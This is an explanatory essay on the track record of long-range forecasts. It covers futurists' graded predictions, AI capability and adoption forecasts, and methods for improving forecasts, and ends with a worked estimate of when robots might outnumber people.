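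The percentages depend on many small decisions. If the ambiguous predictions count as wrong, Asimov's share falls to 35%. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb assigned them the average horizon of the same writer's dated ones. Some scores also depend on how a prediction is read. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years, and Arb marked this wrong. A reader of Karnofsky's post objected to that score. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961, so Heinlein was right if he meant any human spaceflight and wrong if he meant routine travel. Gavin Leech, who worked on the project, recalls often smirking at a claim and then realising that it had come true under another name.

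Karnofsky concluded that the three writers' record was mediocre but far from hopeless. The programmer Dan Luu was much harsher in September 2022. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions as worded. The best of those he could score, Patrick Dixon, got 10% right. Kurzweil got 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%.

Kurzweil's accuracy score depends heavily on how his predictions are graded. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited him with 127 correct or nearly correct predictions out of 147, or 86%. Luu graded the same list at 7%. Karnofsky cites two other assessments, both of predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. In one, about half of the predictions for 2009 were at least weakly true. In the other, false predictions for 2019 outnumbered true ones by almost three to one.

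Luu describes two ways a poor forecaster can gain a good reputation. One is to make vague predictions and claim success when anything similar happens. The other is to make many predictions and mention only the correct ones. Someone who gets 20 of 500 predictions right has a 4% success rate, but can still cite 20 successes. Even an honestly reported success rate is little evidence of skill unless we know how hard the predictions were. The economist Bryan Caplan, for example, has won all 23 of his settled bets, mainly by betting against unlikely events, a method that can't identify a major change before it is nearly certain.

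According to Luu, better forecasters know their subject in detail and examine their own mistakes. His examples are the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of his predictions right, and Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s. But he chose them from memory because they had done well, and he acknowledges that this could bias the comparison. Others who worked the same way may have failed and been forgotten.

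Luu's criticism of Kurzweil's method is more useful for judging forecasts about robots. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year annually. The actual annual increase was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. Kurzweil had rounded up the current rate and then assumed that it would accelerate. Forecasters make the same mistake with robots if they start from the best recent year of humanoid sales and then assume an industrial explosion.

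### AI forecasts that were too late and too early

In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, the oldest from 1950. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts. This suggests many people chose a date close enough to be interesting but far enough away that they wouldn't soon be proved wrong. A new forecast of twenty years could still be right.

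Recent forecasters have usually underestimated how well AI would score on tests. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best AI scores a year later on two tests. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, they predicted about 13%, and the best score was 50%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, they predicted 57%, and the best score was 68%.

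A larger tournament in 2022 had similar results. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and superforecasters spent four months discussing long-run threats such as AI, and that neither group materially changed the other's mind. On a shorter-range question, the superforecasters, despite their good general forecasting records, gave only a 2.3% chance that AI, which was improving quickly, would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Specialists gave an 8.6% chance. AI reached that level in July 2025.

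Forecasts of when AI would come into ordinary use have often been too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they could within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still employ radiologists. In 2019 Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020, and there were none. He has also mostly moved his dates for AI itself later, and *AI 2027* described faster progress than its writers later observed. These well-known examples aren't a representative sample, so they can't show how often such forecasts fail. But they fit the older studies, in which people predicted machines' abilities more accurately than their effects.

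AI systems now make forecasts too, and the best are nearly as accurate as superforecasters on the questions tested so far. ForecastBench, a test the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2024, compares AI systems with people on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. The institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* reports 2026 scores of 70.6% for superforecasters and 67.9% for the best AI systems, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 50% and perfect foresight earns 100%. AI forecasters could also update thousands of related estimates every day, which no panel of people could do. But the test is so new that its results only cover forecasts up to about two years ahead.

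### What improves a long forecast

People can at least learn from the answer to a precise question. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. The actual number was about 6.15 billion, so the forecast was just over 3% too high. A comparable question about robots would need to specify which machines count, whether they must be working, who counts them and by what date. Open Philanthropy also warns that a statistic may no longer exist when it is time to check the forecast, so the question should name a substitute source.

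Conditional forecasts (forecasts of one event on the assumption that another has happened) show where people disagree, even when their final forecasts match. Tetlock and colleagues imagine a forecaster in 1997 who saw a 20% chance that North Korea would survive for ten years, and a 90% chance that it would be a nuclear power if it did. A second forecaster thought survival 90% likely, but a bomb only 20% likely if the country survived. Both put the chance of a nuclear-armed North Korea at 18%, for opposite reasons. North Korea survived and tested a bomb in 2006, so each was right about one step and badly wrong about the other.

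*The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* objects that a long forecast contains so many such conditions that it resembles an opinion poll. Although splitting up a forecast doesn't remove the uncertainty, it helps mainly by letting forecasters see how the early steps turn out and correct the rest before the final date.

Averaging several people's forecasts also helps. In Tetlock's data, the average beat most individuals, and the benefit was largest at 25 years, probably because individual errors had become large and partly cancelled out. But averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares, as the mathematics forecasts show. Combining different methods gives some protection against shared errors. A chip trend and a study of gearbox supply rely on different data, so they are less likely than two surveys of AI researchers to be wrong for the same reason.

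Four months of argument barely changed the minds of participants in the 2022 tournament, so forecasters who disagree may do better to choose early indicators, which are observations that both sides agree are more likely if one particular side is right. One indicator could be a million humanoids doing paid factory work by the end of 2030. The chance of that is perhaps 40% if robots are about to spread quickly and 5% if they aren't. Someone who initially gave a rapid spread a 50% chance should raise that to 89% if the indicator is met, but lower it only to 39% if it isn't. Total shipments would be a worse indicator, because makers can sell many robots for shows and research in either case.

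Frequent revision matters because twenty-year forecasts give little feedback. In *On Futurism*, Hanson imagines paying special attention to eighty-year-olds who have done well over three rounds of twenty-year forecasts, but doubts that people would listen even then. One reader replied that forecasters could make overlapping forecasts and revise them every five or ten years. If a forecaster's predicted date moves later at nearly every revision, the forecaster could have predicted the next delay and should already have included it.

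### A two-step forecast of the robot date

The date when robots outnumber people is easier to examine in two steps, first when general AI arrives and then how fast the number of robots grows. If general AI arrives between 2028 and 2050 and 10 million capable robots are then at work, their number would have to double about 9.7 times to match today's 8.3 billion people. Binder and Forethought estimate that an automated economy could double in about a year, while smartphone sales doubled every two and a half years during their fast growth.

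| General AI arrives in | Robots double every year | Robots double every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2038 | 2052 |
| 2050 | 2060 | 2074 |

The dates span about 36.5 years. Uncertainty about when general AI arrives accounts for 22 of those years (60%), and uncertainty about the doubling time accounts for the other 14.5 (40%). If general AI arrived in 2032, the range would shrink to 2042–2056.

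The earliest date requires both steps to be fast, and the latest requires both to be slow. If every value in each range is equally likely and the two steps are independent, there is an 80% chance that the date falls between 2046 and 2066. But rapid AI progress could also speed up factory construction, and if the two steps' durations moved exactly together, the 80% range would widen to 2041–2071. If general AI came late, on the other hand, robot makers would have had longer to improve their hardware, so the doublings might be faster and the range narrower.

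The calculation also assumes that the first 10 million capable robots appear at the same time as general AI. If makers start from 200,000 a year and expand along the range of paths that Denain and Rivière describe, building 10 million takes three to five years, which moves the earliest date from 2038 to between 2041 and 2043. The latest date could instead be earlier, because 100 million robots might already exist in 2050 and need only better software. That would save 3.3 doublings, or about eight years at the slower rate, and move the latest date to 2066. If the existing hands and joints were not good enough, as Brooks and Lee might expect, the wait for capable robots could be ten years or more, and every date in the table would be later by the same amount.

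The table also assumes a constant doubling time, although falling costs could speed up the later doublings and shortages could slow them down.

The years 2028 and 2050 roughly match the Metaculus date for "weakly general" AI and the median date from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, but they are not firm limits, and general AI could arrive after 2050 or never. The table is therefore a conditional forecast. For illustration, if there is a 60% chance of general AI by 2050, and a 50% chance that people would then want one robot each and be able to build them at these rates, the chance that robots outnumber people by 2074 through this route is 30%. Robots could also outnumber people without general AI if enough households bought simple ones.

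A forecast with a range of several decades is still useful for planning. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert and two colleagues at RAND recommended choosing policies that work acceptably in many possible futures over the policy that works best in the most likely future. A government that stopped funding pensions because it expected robots to make everyone rich by 2040 would leave many retired people poor if the robots came in 2074. It could instead keep collecting contributions and commit to reviewing its taxes on wages and capital once robots did, say, 5% of paid physical work. That plan would do little harm if robots came late, and would give the government time to adjust if they came early.
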